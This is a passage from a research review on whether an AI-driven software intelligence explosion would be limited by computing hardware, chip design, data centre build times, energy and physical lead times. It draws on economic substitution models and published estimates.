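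These projects weaken one of the reasons for placing chip technology second, because an AI company that designs its own chips no longer depends entirely on outsiders for examples of how the work is done. However, Huxiu reports that established chip companies still hold most real design data and that their experience is hard to copy. New manufacturing processes also still need physical experiments. The chip technology loop may therefore split, with design accelerating alongside software while manufacturing methods improve more slowly.

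Faster chip design does not speed up the supply of chips equally. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more in 2027. The chip is not designed for training new models, although it could free other chips for that purpose. Until new chips arrive in large numbers, AI researchers have to make improvements with existing hardware.

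## Does AI research need ever more computing hardware?

AI researchers limited to existing hardware could still think of new algorithms, but they would have to test most of them on computers, because many machine learning ideas that sound promising fail when tried. A company that added a million AI researchers without adding chips might find that most of them spent their time waiting for results. If so, the software loop could not run for long without the slower loops that supply hardware.

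Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, sets out this objection before answering it. AI researchers could at first get more out of each chip by designing experiments carefully and stopping hopeless ones early. Once they had cut this waste, they could run only a fixed number of experiments, while each new idea would take more experiments to find than the last, so progress would slow however clever the researchers were.

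This kind of research uses computing power to run the AI researchers, run their experiments, and train the finished model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. "Experiments" here covers all training that did not directly shape a released model. The objection is mostly about experiments, but the final training run can also become a bottleneck.

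### How fixed hardware limits research

Economists describe the trade-off between hardware and labour with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is hardware, L is research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight of hardware, between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace hardware. It determines σ, the elasticity of substitution in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, through σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a negative ρ means that σ is below 1.

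When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the hardware term remains, so Y cannot exceed α^(1/ρ) times K. If α is 0.5 and ρ is −1, even infinitely many perfect researchers could at most double today's pace with today's hardware. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace. There is no ceiling when ρ is zero, where the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α), or when ρ is positive.

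The following table shows how much faster research would become if labour grew and hardware stayed the same, with α at 0.5:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

The bottom two rows are almost the same with ten times the labour, but they differ by a factor of 16 with 100,000 times the labour. It would therefore be hard to tell from a software loop's early speed whether it was heading for a ceiling.

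Progress would also slow from the ceiling speed. In the equation for the software loop, research effort has to keep growing to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, so if limited hardware stops that growth, the growth rate of software falls. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when σ is below 1, software can explode only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

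Fixed hardware weakens the loop even when there is no ceiling. At ρ = 0, labour accounts for only a share 1−α of research effort, so r, the returns to research, must be multiplied by that share. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate from OpenAI's spending that hardware makes up about two thirds of research inputs. Multiplying by the remaining third lowers their central estimate of r for language models from about 1.9 to about 0.6, and the loop slows down. Eth and Davidson only halved their estimates of r to allow for fixed hardware, so much of the disagreement is about the size of hardware's share. Ho and Whitfill infer that share from budgets, which is reasonable only if companies spend each dollar where it advances research the most.

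### What AI companies' budgets reveal

The debate started with a figure from manufacturing because there was none for AI research. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate that σ between labour and capital in US factories is about 0.7, or ρ of about −0.4. They argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would end before software became even ten times as efficient.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI companies directly. They collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024, and estimated σ from how the companies responded to prices. Suppose computing power becomes half as expensive relative to staff. A company that wants the most research for its money will double its computing power per employee if σ is 1, which leaves the split of its budget unchanged, and quadruple it if σ is 2.

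When Whitfill and Wu measured hardware as raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour a very good replacement for hardware. Their estimate fell to −0.10 when they measured hardware as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

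The two results differ because, relative to wages, the price of computing power fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. As computing power became much cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if they were substituting it for staff. But leading models grew so quickly that the price of a single full-size experiment rose more than wages did. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on something while its price rises, they probably have no good substitute for it.

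The data are too weak to show which reading is right, with only 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. The exact ratio doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but a constant ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some of the salaries come from job advertisements.

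The first estimate is not convincing either. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not change the answer, but it changes the answer completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The study is still useful because it shows that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

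### Davidson's replies

Davidson argues that estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy do not transfer to AI. Those estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Most also cover only short periods. Over longer periods, firms find ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and a ρ of about 0 fits long-run growth well. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

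The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. The Forethought note mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would advance if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If ρ were −0.4, the speedup would stay slightly below six times even with infinitely many perfect researchers. The survey is therefore a reason to doubt that the manufacturing figure applies to AI, but eight guesses are weak evidence about the true value of ρ.

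Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and a list of what unlimited labour could do, such as optimising every part of the software and thinking of much better ideas to test. A washing machine factory has fewer such opportunities. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so hardware would not hold back a software explosion until its later stages.

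His most important reply is that K should measure the experiments researchers can run, and better software lets them run more of them on the same chips. If an algorithm doubles the efficiency of AI, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles Y whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling rises along with the software, and the loop accelerates if r is above 1, just as it would if research needed no hardware.

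Critics can answer that test models have to improve along with the best models. A better algorithm improves a company's largest model as much as its test models, so the company can't run any more tests at close to full size than before.

Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from tests that use a smaller and smaller fraction of a company's computing power. The continued decline matters because a single reduction would give only a one-time gain. If researchers learned to work with tests a thousandth of the full size, for example, they could run a thousand times as many, but the number would not keep growing. Whitfill and Wu's model includes such a gain, and a fixed gain does not change the conditions for an explosion.

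Extrapolating from small training runs to large ones has often gone wrong so far, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how hard it has proved. In 2020, a widely used study concluded that developers with more computing power should spend it mainly on larger models and less on extra data. A 2022 study found that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues explain that later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 study. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look unpromising at small scale but work at large scale. For example, training models to reason step by step would probably have seemed a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

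Human researchers made these mistakes, and AI researchers might make fewer of them. AI researchers would also have a stronger reason to improve small tests if they couldn't get more chips. But Davidson's reply depends on this improvement continuing through many doublings of software, and no one has shown that it can.

He also points out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-full-size experiments. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence that researchers don't need a constant number of full-size tests. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue if hardware were fixed, because training runs were growing throughout those years, and their growth may itself have produced much of the measured progress.

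Finally, Davidson argues that AI needs only one route to improvement that uses little computing power. If large experiments became the limiting factor, researchers could instead improve the tools around a finished model or use AI-generated training data. Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on existing hardware. That range includes Anson Ho's estimate of about 15%, although Ho expects hardware bottlenecks to be strong.

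### Algorithms that need large training runs

A company might run plenty of experiments and have excellent ideas but still lack the hardware to benefit from them. For example, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. Ho's review for Epoch AI treats this need for hardware as a separate bottleneck from the need for experiments.

In a revised version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much of the progress between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale. They can account for an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold at the size of leading training runs in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352. Dividing computing power better between model size and data, the correction that followed the 2022 study, contributed another factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with scale, and together they make up 88% of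 the total when counted in doublings. All the other improvements in the estimate contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

They also calculate how much apparent progress comes from scale alone, using a series of ever larger models that share one modern design. The models seem to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so that comparison shows no progress. An estimate of r that attributes the 63% to researchers therefore includes gains that came from using more chips.

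Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to a million has no effect. If T then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000, because the added computing power lets the better algorithms take effect. If AI development worked this way, automated researchers could quickly design much better algorithms but would then have to wait for more hardware to benefit from them.

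Gundlach and colleagues add that such innovations are hard to recognise early because they look modest in small tests. A hardware shortage could therefore prevent researchers from finding the best designs as well as from using them.

The evidence has large gaps. The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from very small training runs. The total changes if the measured difference in scaling between the two designs is a quarter larger or smaller, but the two scale-dependent gains still account for most of it. The study does not test improvements in data, and it ends in 2023, before training on reasoning became important.

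Past progress may also have depended on scale because developers expected to have more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies with rapidly growing hardware had little reason to look for algorithms that excel in small training runs. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for such algorithms, as some university laboratories already do. The historical pattern would then reflect what developers searched for, and a software loop could follow a different pattern.

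Recent progress somewhat supports this possibility. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in the computing power used to train them, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. But he doubts that large gains at a fixed scale will be easy to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found more of them already. That argument is somewhat weaker if the AI systems doing the research are much more numerous and capable than the people who searched before them.

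### What a hardware slowdown would do

If AI progress depends on growing hardware, slower hardware growth should slow it down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate by how much in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure a system's ability by its time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the system has a 50% chance of completing it. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading systems doubled about every seven months, while the computing power used for research and training also grew exponentially.

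Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, written here as A × C, with A for the quality of algorithms and C for training computing power. Algorithms improve according to an equation like the one for the software loop, except that the only research input is E, the computing power for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the long run, A then grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments take constant shares of a company's computing power, slower hardware growth reduces progress because both training runs and the experiments that improve algorithms grow more slowly. The time horizon's growth rate ends up proportional to that of hardware, so if hardware's growth rate halves, the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

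Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The more demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the years of slow growth.

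A test of part of the model compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are the same and only the training compute differs. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model requires, over about four orders of magnitude. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it provides no evidence that researchers' labour is irrelevant to finding better algorithms.

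The model rules out a software-only explosion by assuming that research labour is irrelevant. Labour does not appear in the equation, so a million AI researchers would improve algorithms no faster than one, and software growth always fades if hardware is fixed. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and make their forecast conditional on no such explosion occurring. The delays are therefore not evidence against the software loop. In an appendix they add human labour, and the results stay the same if hiring slows along with hardware. If AI supplied the labour instead, and better software increased that supply, an explosion would again be possible when r multiplied by labour's share exceeded 1, the condition that Ho and Whitfill use.

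The once steady trend behind the forecast has also sped up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports METR's updated figures, in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days since 2023. In the model, only faster growth in hardware could cause this.

### Newer experiments

The most relevant recent experiment compares the returns to human and AI research effort on one small problem. METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that each 1% improvement in speed takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. METR then measured what AI agents achieved on a given budget, which covered running both the agents and their experiments. The "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the budget at which people become better value than agents.

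The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their returns fell much faster than those of human contributors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, performance roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Since this budget covered experiments as well as thinking, the agents seem to have been limited more by a lack of good ideas than by computing power. But this result comes from a single run with the agents of mid-2026, and a contest with such a small model cannot show whether the improvements would also work in a large one.

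AI companies can use the same chips to run AI workers or experiments, so they now have to trade one against the other. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently found AI labour more valuable than some of the experiments it displaced. This fits poorly with the idea that extra labour is useless without extra experiments, although the share probably started very low and the first AI workers may have filled the most obvious gaps.

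Even the newest models do not settle the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers and explicitly leaves out shortages for experiments and training. It allows the elasticity of substitution between research tasks to be anywhere from 0 to 0.83, partly because published estimates for research computing and labour range from perfect complements to substitutes.

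Better evidence would require varying labour and hardware separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of each and compare their progress. Using AI agents instead of human staff would make this cheaper. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still. Ho and Whitfill propose similar trials with random computing budgets, along with tests of whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Testing whether improvements carry over requires enough hardware to train a leading model, so only a few organisations could do so.

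## How long physical production takes and how far AI could shorten it

If AI research keeps needing more hardware, the pace of a takeoff depends on how quickly industry can supply it. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI estimated the lead time of each stage (the time from planning a project to using the result). The table below combines these estimates with figures from Davidson and colleagues for training runs and chip stocks, and with the chip design times described earlier.

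| Step | Usual time | Recent evidence | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | About 3 months | Refining a finished model is much quicker | Amount of computation |
| Designing a new AI chip | 18 to 24 months | 9 months for OpenAI's Jalapeño | Engineering and checking |
| Making as much AI computing power as already exists | About 12 months | 8 to 9 months at recent growth rates | Factory capacity, memory, packaging |
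| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years | New machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive | Tool deliveries, fine-tuning |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years | About 3 years for construction alone at TSMC's site in Arizona | Permits, construction, tools |
| Building a gigawatt data centre | 1 to 3 years | Plans range from 2 to 5 years | Construction, electrical equipment |
| Building a large power plant | 2 to 3 years | Makers of gas turbines have full order books for three years | Turbines, permits |
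| Connecting to the grid | Up to several years | 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting worldwide | Queues, rules, new power lines |

The estimated time to match the existing chip stock already looks too long. Davidson and colleagues based it on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about once a year. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all the world's AI chips tripled in 2025, doubling in less than eight months. More recently it has grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a doubling time of nearly nine months.

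Data centre build times vary widely. Elon Musk's xAI built Colossus, with more than 100,000 AI chips, in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Meta expected its Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years. The data centre company Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts in Abilene, Texas, two years after starting construction. Epoch AI chose a fairly low estimate of build time because such sites open in phases, and the first buildings can run AI while the rest are still being built.

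Waiting times for electricity are the least certain. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of slides for the International Energy Agency, plots six bottlenecks for data centres on a scale that runs to six years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit.

### Which delays intelligence could remove

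Builders finished the Colossus data centre in about four months without help from superhuman AI. Such work often takes two years, so most of the usual delay cannot come from physical limits. But Colossus is one site of about 300 megawatts, and it does not show that everyone could build that fast at once, because builders compete for the same equipment.

Equipment delivery is the clearest example of a delay that better planning alone cannot remove. A chip factory waits 12 to 18 months for new machines, mostly from ASML, and then has to install and adjust them. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) reports that orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the main manufacturers have committed their capacity to 2028 and beyond. Turbine buyers spend most of their wait behind other customers.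 AI could help a turbine maker get more from its existing plant, but a large increase in output requires new production lines, which also take time to build.

Many US developers who face long waits for a grid connection plan to generate electricity on site from natural gas instead. The IEA calculates that they need 30% to 70% more generating equipment than their demand alone would require, because the supply has to be reliable and an AI data centre's power use can swing by more than half its capacity within a second. This equipment includes the same scarce turbines, so developers replace part of the wait for a grid connection with a wait for turbines. A more capable AI might find a better alternative, but bypassing an obstacle may save less time than it first appears to.

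Grid connections offer more room for improvement. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of stalled projects, including power plants, batteries and large users such as data centres. It estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect in the near term, so nearly two thirds of the stalled capacity might not have to wait for the grid to expand.

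Part of this improvement would come from better information and control, which AI is well suited to provide. A power line that is full on the hottest afternoon of the year may have spare capacity the rest of the time, so a data centre that agrees to use less power on that afternoon could connect sooner. AI can forecast the load and schedule the computing around it. But the grid company still has to accept the arrangement, and energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest barrier to using AI. Open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, so outside developers often can't do the analysis for them.

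Permits are slow mainly because of institutions. US federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, longer than the roughly 2.5 years it took to build a US chip factory between 2010 and 2020. AI could write an application in hours and answer officials' questions immediately, but it could not make residents want a data centre nearby, and the IEA reports that local opposition is growing. Governments can speed up permitting without AI by changing the rules, and developers can save time by applying before they have raised all the money. Epoch AI expects environmental reviews to be less of an obstacle in the current US political climate.

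Shortages of skilled workers are harder to judge. Epoch AI's estimates leave out the time needed to train enough people for a large expansion of chip-making. AI could shorten training by guiding less experienced workers through unfamiliar tasks, but people will still have to install pipes and cables until robots can do it.

The delays hardest to remove involve learning by doing. A new chip factory usually makes many faulty chips at first, and the share of working chips rises gradually. AI may find the cause of a defect sooner, but it still has to wait for the factory to process more wafers.

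Epoch AI says robots and AI-optimised designs might shorten lead times, but calls this very speculative. Intelligence seems most useful where people are waiting for a plan, a calculation or a decision, and least useful in the short run where they are waiting for a machine to be built.

### How AI has sped up chip design and code

AI's strongest record in hardware work so far is in chip design, where the main examples are OpenAI's Jalapeño and Architect Labs' Redwood. But faster design shortens the chip technology loop by a smaller proportion than it shortens the design work. If a new chip takes 21 months to design, and factories then need nine months to produce as much computing power as the world already has, the whole cycle takes 30 months. Cutting design to nine months, as with Jalapeño, would shorten the cycle to 18 months. Cutting it to two weeks, roughly as with Redwood, would shorten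 the cycle to nine and a half months, making design about forty times as fast but the cycle only about three times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because this calculation leaves out the time needed to manufacture and test the first samples.

AI has also improved the code that runs on chips. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a coding agent in which Gemini models propose programs and automatic tests select the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up an important routine in Gemini's training by 23%, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Experts had previously needed weeks to optimise such a routine, while AlphaEvolve needed days of automated experiments. It also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the simplified circuit in the design of a future AI chip.

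The drop from 23% to 1% shows how little one improvement may contribute when the rest of the system stays the same. However, a company can install better code on all its existing hardware at once, whereas the improved circuit is useful only after a factory has made the new chip. Code for chips therefore belongs with the software loop in terms of cycle time, even though its purpose is to get more from hardware.

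Efficiency gains can also reduce the hardware a task needs. The IEA estimates that better software and hardware have recently cut the energy used per AI task by at least a factor of ten a year. This has not reduced total demand, because people use AI more and for harder work. A task for an AI agent or a video generator can require hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. But the same improvement lets a data centre with a fixed power supply do more AI research.

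### Why short cycles do not always win

A loop's growth rate depends on the gain in each cycle as well as on how often the cycle repeats. If each cycle multiplies performance by G and takes T months, then:

growth per year = G^(12/T)

Suppose software improves 1.5-fold every three months, while a new generation of chips and factories brings a tenfold gain every three years. The software loop then grows about fivefold a year and the hardware loop about 2.2-fold. The numbers are only illustrative, but small changes to them can reverse the order:

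| Gain per cycle | Cycle time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3 months | 5.1-fold |
| 1.2-fold | 3 months | 2.1-fold |
| Tenfold | 3 years | 2.2-fold |
| Tenfold | 17 months | 5.1-fold |
| Tenfold | 1 year | Tenfold |

The hardware loop catches up with the software loop when its cycle falls to about 17 months, and is twice as fast when it falls to a year. To catch up, AI would have to cut slightly more than half of the original three years. Whether it can depends on how much of that time is unavoidable physical work. If design, permits and queues take 24 months and unavoidable work takes 12, enough intelligence and cooperation could put the hardware loop ahead. If the unavoidable work takes 18 months, the hardware loop stays behind however capable the AI is.

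Hardware can also overtake software during a takeoff without becoming any faster, even if software starts well ahead. If good ideas become scarce and the software gain per cycle falls from 1.5-fold to 1.2-fold, software grows slightly more slowly than hardware does on its original three-year cycle.

The formula assumes that each cycle begins when the last one ends. In practice, companies start new factories before the previous ones open. Even if each factory takes four years to build, a new one can open every year, or every month if enough builders work in parallel. Hardware can therefore grow quickly despite long lead times. But a factory that opens this year was planned several years ago, so it cannot use most of the advances AI has produced since then. Overlapping projects increase the supply of hardware but do not shorten the time a new idea takes to pass through the loop.

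### How fast hardware and energy are growing now

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Nvidia began selling its H100 chip. Epoch AI also estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge.

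Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI's measure of this capacity includes memory and communication between chips as well as how many calculations the chips can do. An agent working on a long task constantly moves data in and out of memory, so a chip with better memory may run many more agents even if its arithmetic is only slightly faster. This matters for the software loop because the number of AI researchers a company can run may grow almost twice as fast as the usual measure of computing power suggests.

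Growth can also be uneven. Shipments of Google's AI chips by its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their total computing power rose even more, doubling, because the newer chips were more powerful. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold growth a year.

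Electricity use is growing much more slowly. In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA's World Energy Outlook, published in November, raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000. That would be growth of about 16% a year from 2025. In April the IEA also projected that electricity use by AI-focused data centres would triple over the same five years, growing by about 25% a year.

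Companies want to build much more data centre capacity. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the November outlook lists 93 large AI data centres with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, and describes power grids as a tighter limit than AI chips. Fifty gigawatts is roughly Britain's peak electricity demand. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would use more power than the whole region's current peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Rystad Energy thinks more than half of the data centre capacity that developers have announced is unlikely to be built by 2035.

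Chip production has its own bottlenecks. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, to last until at least the end of 2027. The November outlook also lists advanced packaging as a limit. Manufacturers cannot finish an AI chip without both, so adding capacity at one stage, such as printing processors, achieves little until the others catch up.

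It is less clear whether the IEA's energy projection would force computing power to grow more slowly. OpenAI's data centre electricity capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so each unit of electricity capacity supported about a third more computing each year. If that efficiency gain continued, a tripling of electricity use would support about 13 times as much AI computing power in 2030 as in 2025. Growth would average 1.7-fold a year, well below the recent 2.6-fold.

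The worldwide figures for 2025 suggest a more favourable trend. Computing power tripled while electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by only 50%, which would mean efficiency doubled in a year. If efficiency kept doubling every year, the projected electricity supply would let computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year. The 2025 figures probably overstate the efficiency gain, though, because chips installed late in the year used electricity for only a few months. Energy is therefore likely to slow hardware growth somewhat before 2030, but the evidence does not show by how much.

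### Why the predicted slowdown has not yet come

In its 2025 article, Epoch AI predicted that growth in AI companies' computing power would probably slow soon. Companies could rent small amounts of hardware almost immediately, but larger investments would require new data centres, then power plants, and eventually chip factories. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale would add about a year to the lead time. This estimate was rough, since the article also used a figure of eight months and described four months as plausible.

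In this argument, longer lead times slow investment because investors are cautious. Spending a thousand times as much at once would be ruinous if the resulting AI earned too little, so they would increase spending perhaps tenfold, wait for the new system to reach customers, and then decide whether to continue. Each wait is longer when construction takes longer. When Epoch AI made its estimate, OpenAI's hardware was worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch calculated that longer lead times would delay its growth to a trillion dollars from around 2030 to around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

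So far, spending by the leading companies has sped up. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The world's supply of new AI chips has also kept growing. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

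Investors have evidently paid for new projects before knowing whether earlier ones would succeed. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected this to rise another 75% in 2026. Rapidly growing revenue probably made this easier by giving investors evidence of returns while the next data centres were still under construction.

The leading companies have also outgrown the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output, but this can't continue indefinitely. If a company had 10% of the world's AI computing power and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, the company would have the entire supply in a little over five years. Long before then, its growth would depend on how quickly the chip industry could expand.

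At that point, long lead times would make investment riskier. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, a chip factory upgrade that takes two years has to be planned for about six times today's demand, and a new factory that takes four years has to be planned for about 39 times. A manufacturer that builds for this growth may go bankrupt if the forecast is wrong, but planning more cautiously contributes to a shortage if it is right. This problem exists even if construction goes perfectly, and AI could reduce it only by making demand easier to predict or factories quicker to build.

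Money may become a limit sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend increasingly on lenders and shareholders, who might stop funding it if AI revenue is lower than expected.

The record since 2025 is good evidence against an early slowdown, but spending has not yet reached the level at which the longest lead times would apply. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year, only a little more than the $30 billion at which Epoch AI expected companies to need major upgrades to chip factories. Epoch AI expected them to need entirely new factories at investments of around $300 billion. Upgrades to existing factories can support growth until then, but after that the next increase in supply may take four or five years.

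## Do gains in AI software carry over to factories and laboratories?

Factories and power plants have long waits because of the way people build them today. A jump in AI software might shorten these waits, but only if better AI researchers also lead to better laboratory work, manufacturing and construction. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade, even if the software loop never accelerates.

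### A century of progress in a decade

In 2025 they estimated that the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of it could run about ten times as many AI systems of a given ability as a year earlier. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. Once AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, total research effort would start growing as fast as the number of AI workers.

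MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing at that point and that no software loop takes off. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

The model uses the equation for the software loop to relate research effort to technology across the whole economy. It sets λ (the effect of more researchers working at once) to 0.75 and β (how quickly ideas become harder to find) to 2.4, based on economic data from 1930 to 2015. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75/2.4 × 4%, or 1.25% a year. After a century at that rate, technology would be about 3.5 times as good.

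Fitting a century of progress into a decade means progressing ten times as fast, which initially takes about 21.5 times as much research effort because λ is 0.75. Effort then has to grow by 40% a year to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, reaching about 620 times its original level by the end of the decade (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰). The conservative scenario provides far more, enough for over 300 years of progress at the old rate.

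These values imply that r, the returns to research, is about 0.3 for technology as a whole, far too low for a loop that accelerates by itself. The argument still holds because the extra research effort comes from cheaper and more efficient AI, and does not depend on the new technology feeding back into research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is weakest on the physical side of research. They accept that experiments, equipment and manual work would slow progress, so they raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of 1,000. But this allowance assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, a shortage of experiments would limit progress no matter how much thinking is added, just as fixed hardware might limit AI research.

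They also consider a harsher assumption, suggested by Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same fixed amount to the speed of progress. Ten million times today's research effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, but effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If it grows steadily until then, progress averages about seven times today's speed, which gives 70 years of progress instead of 300. Ideas becoming harder to find would reduce this further.

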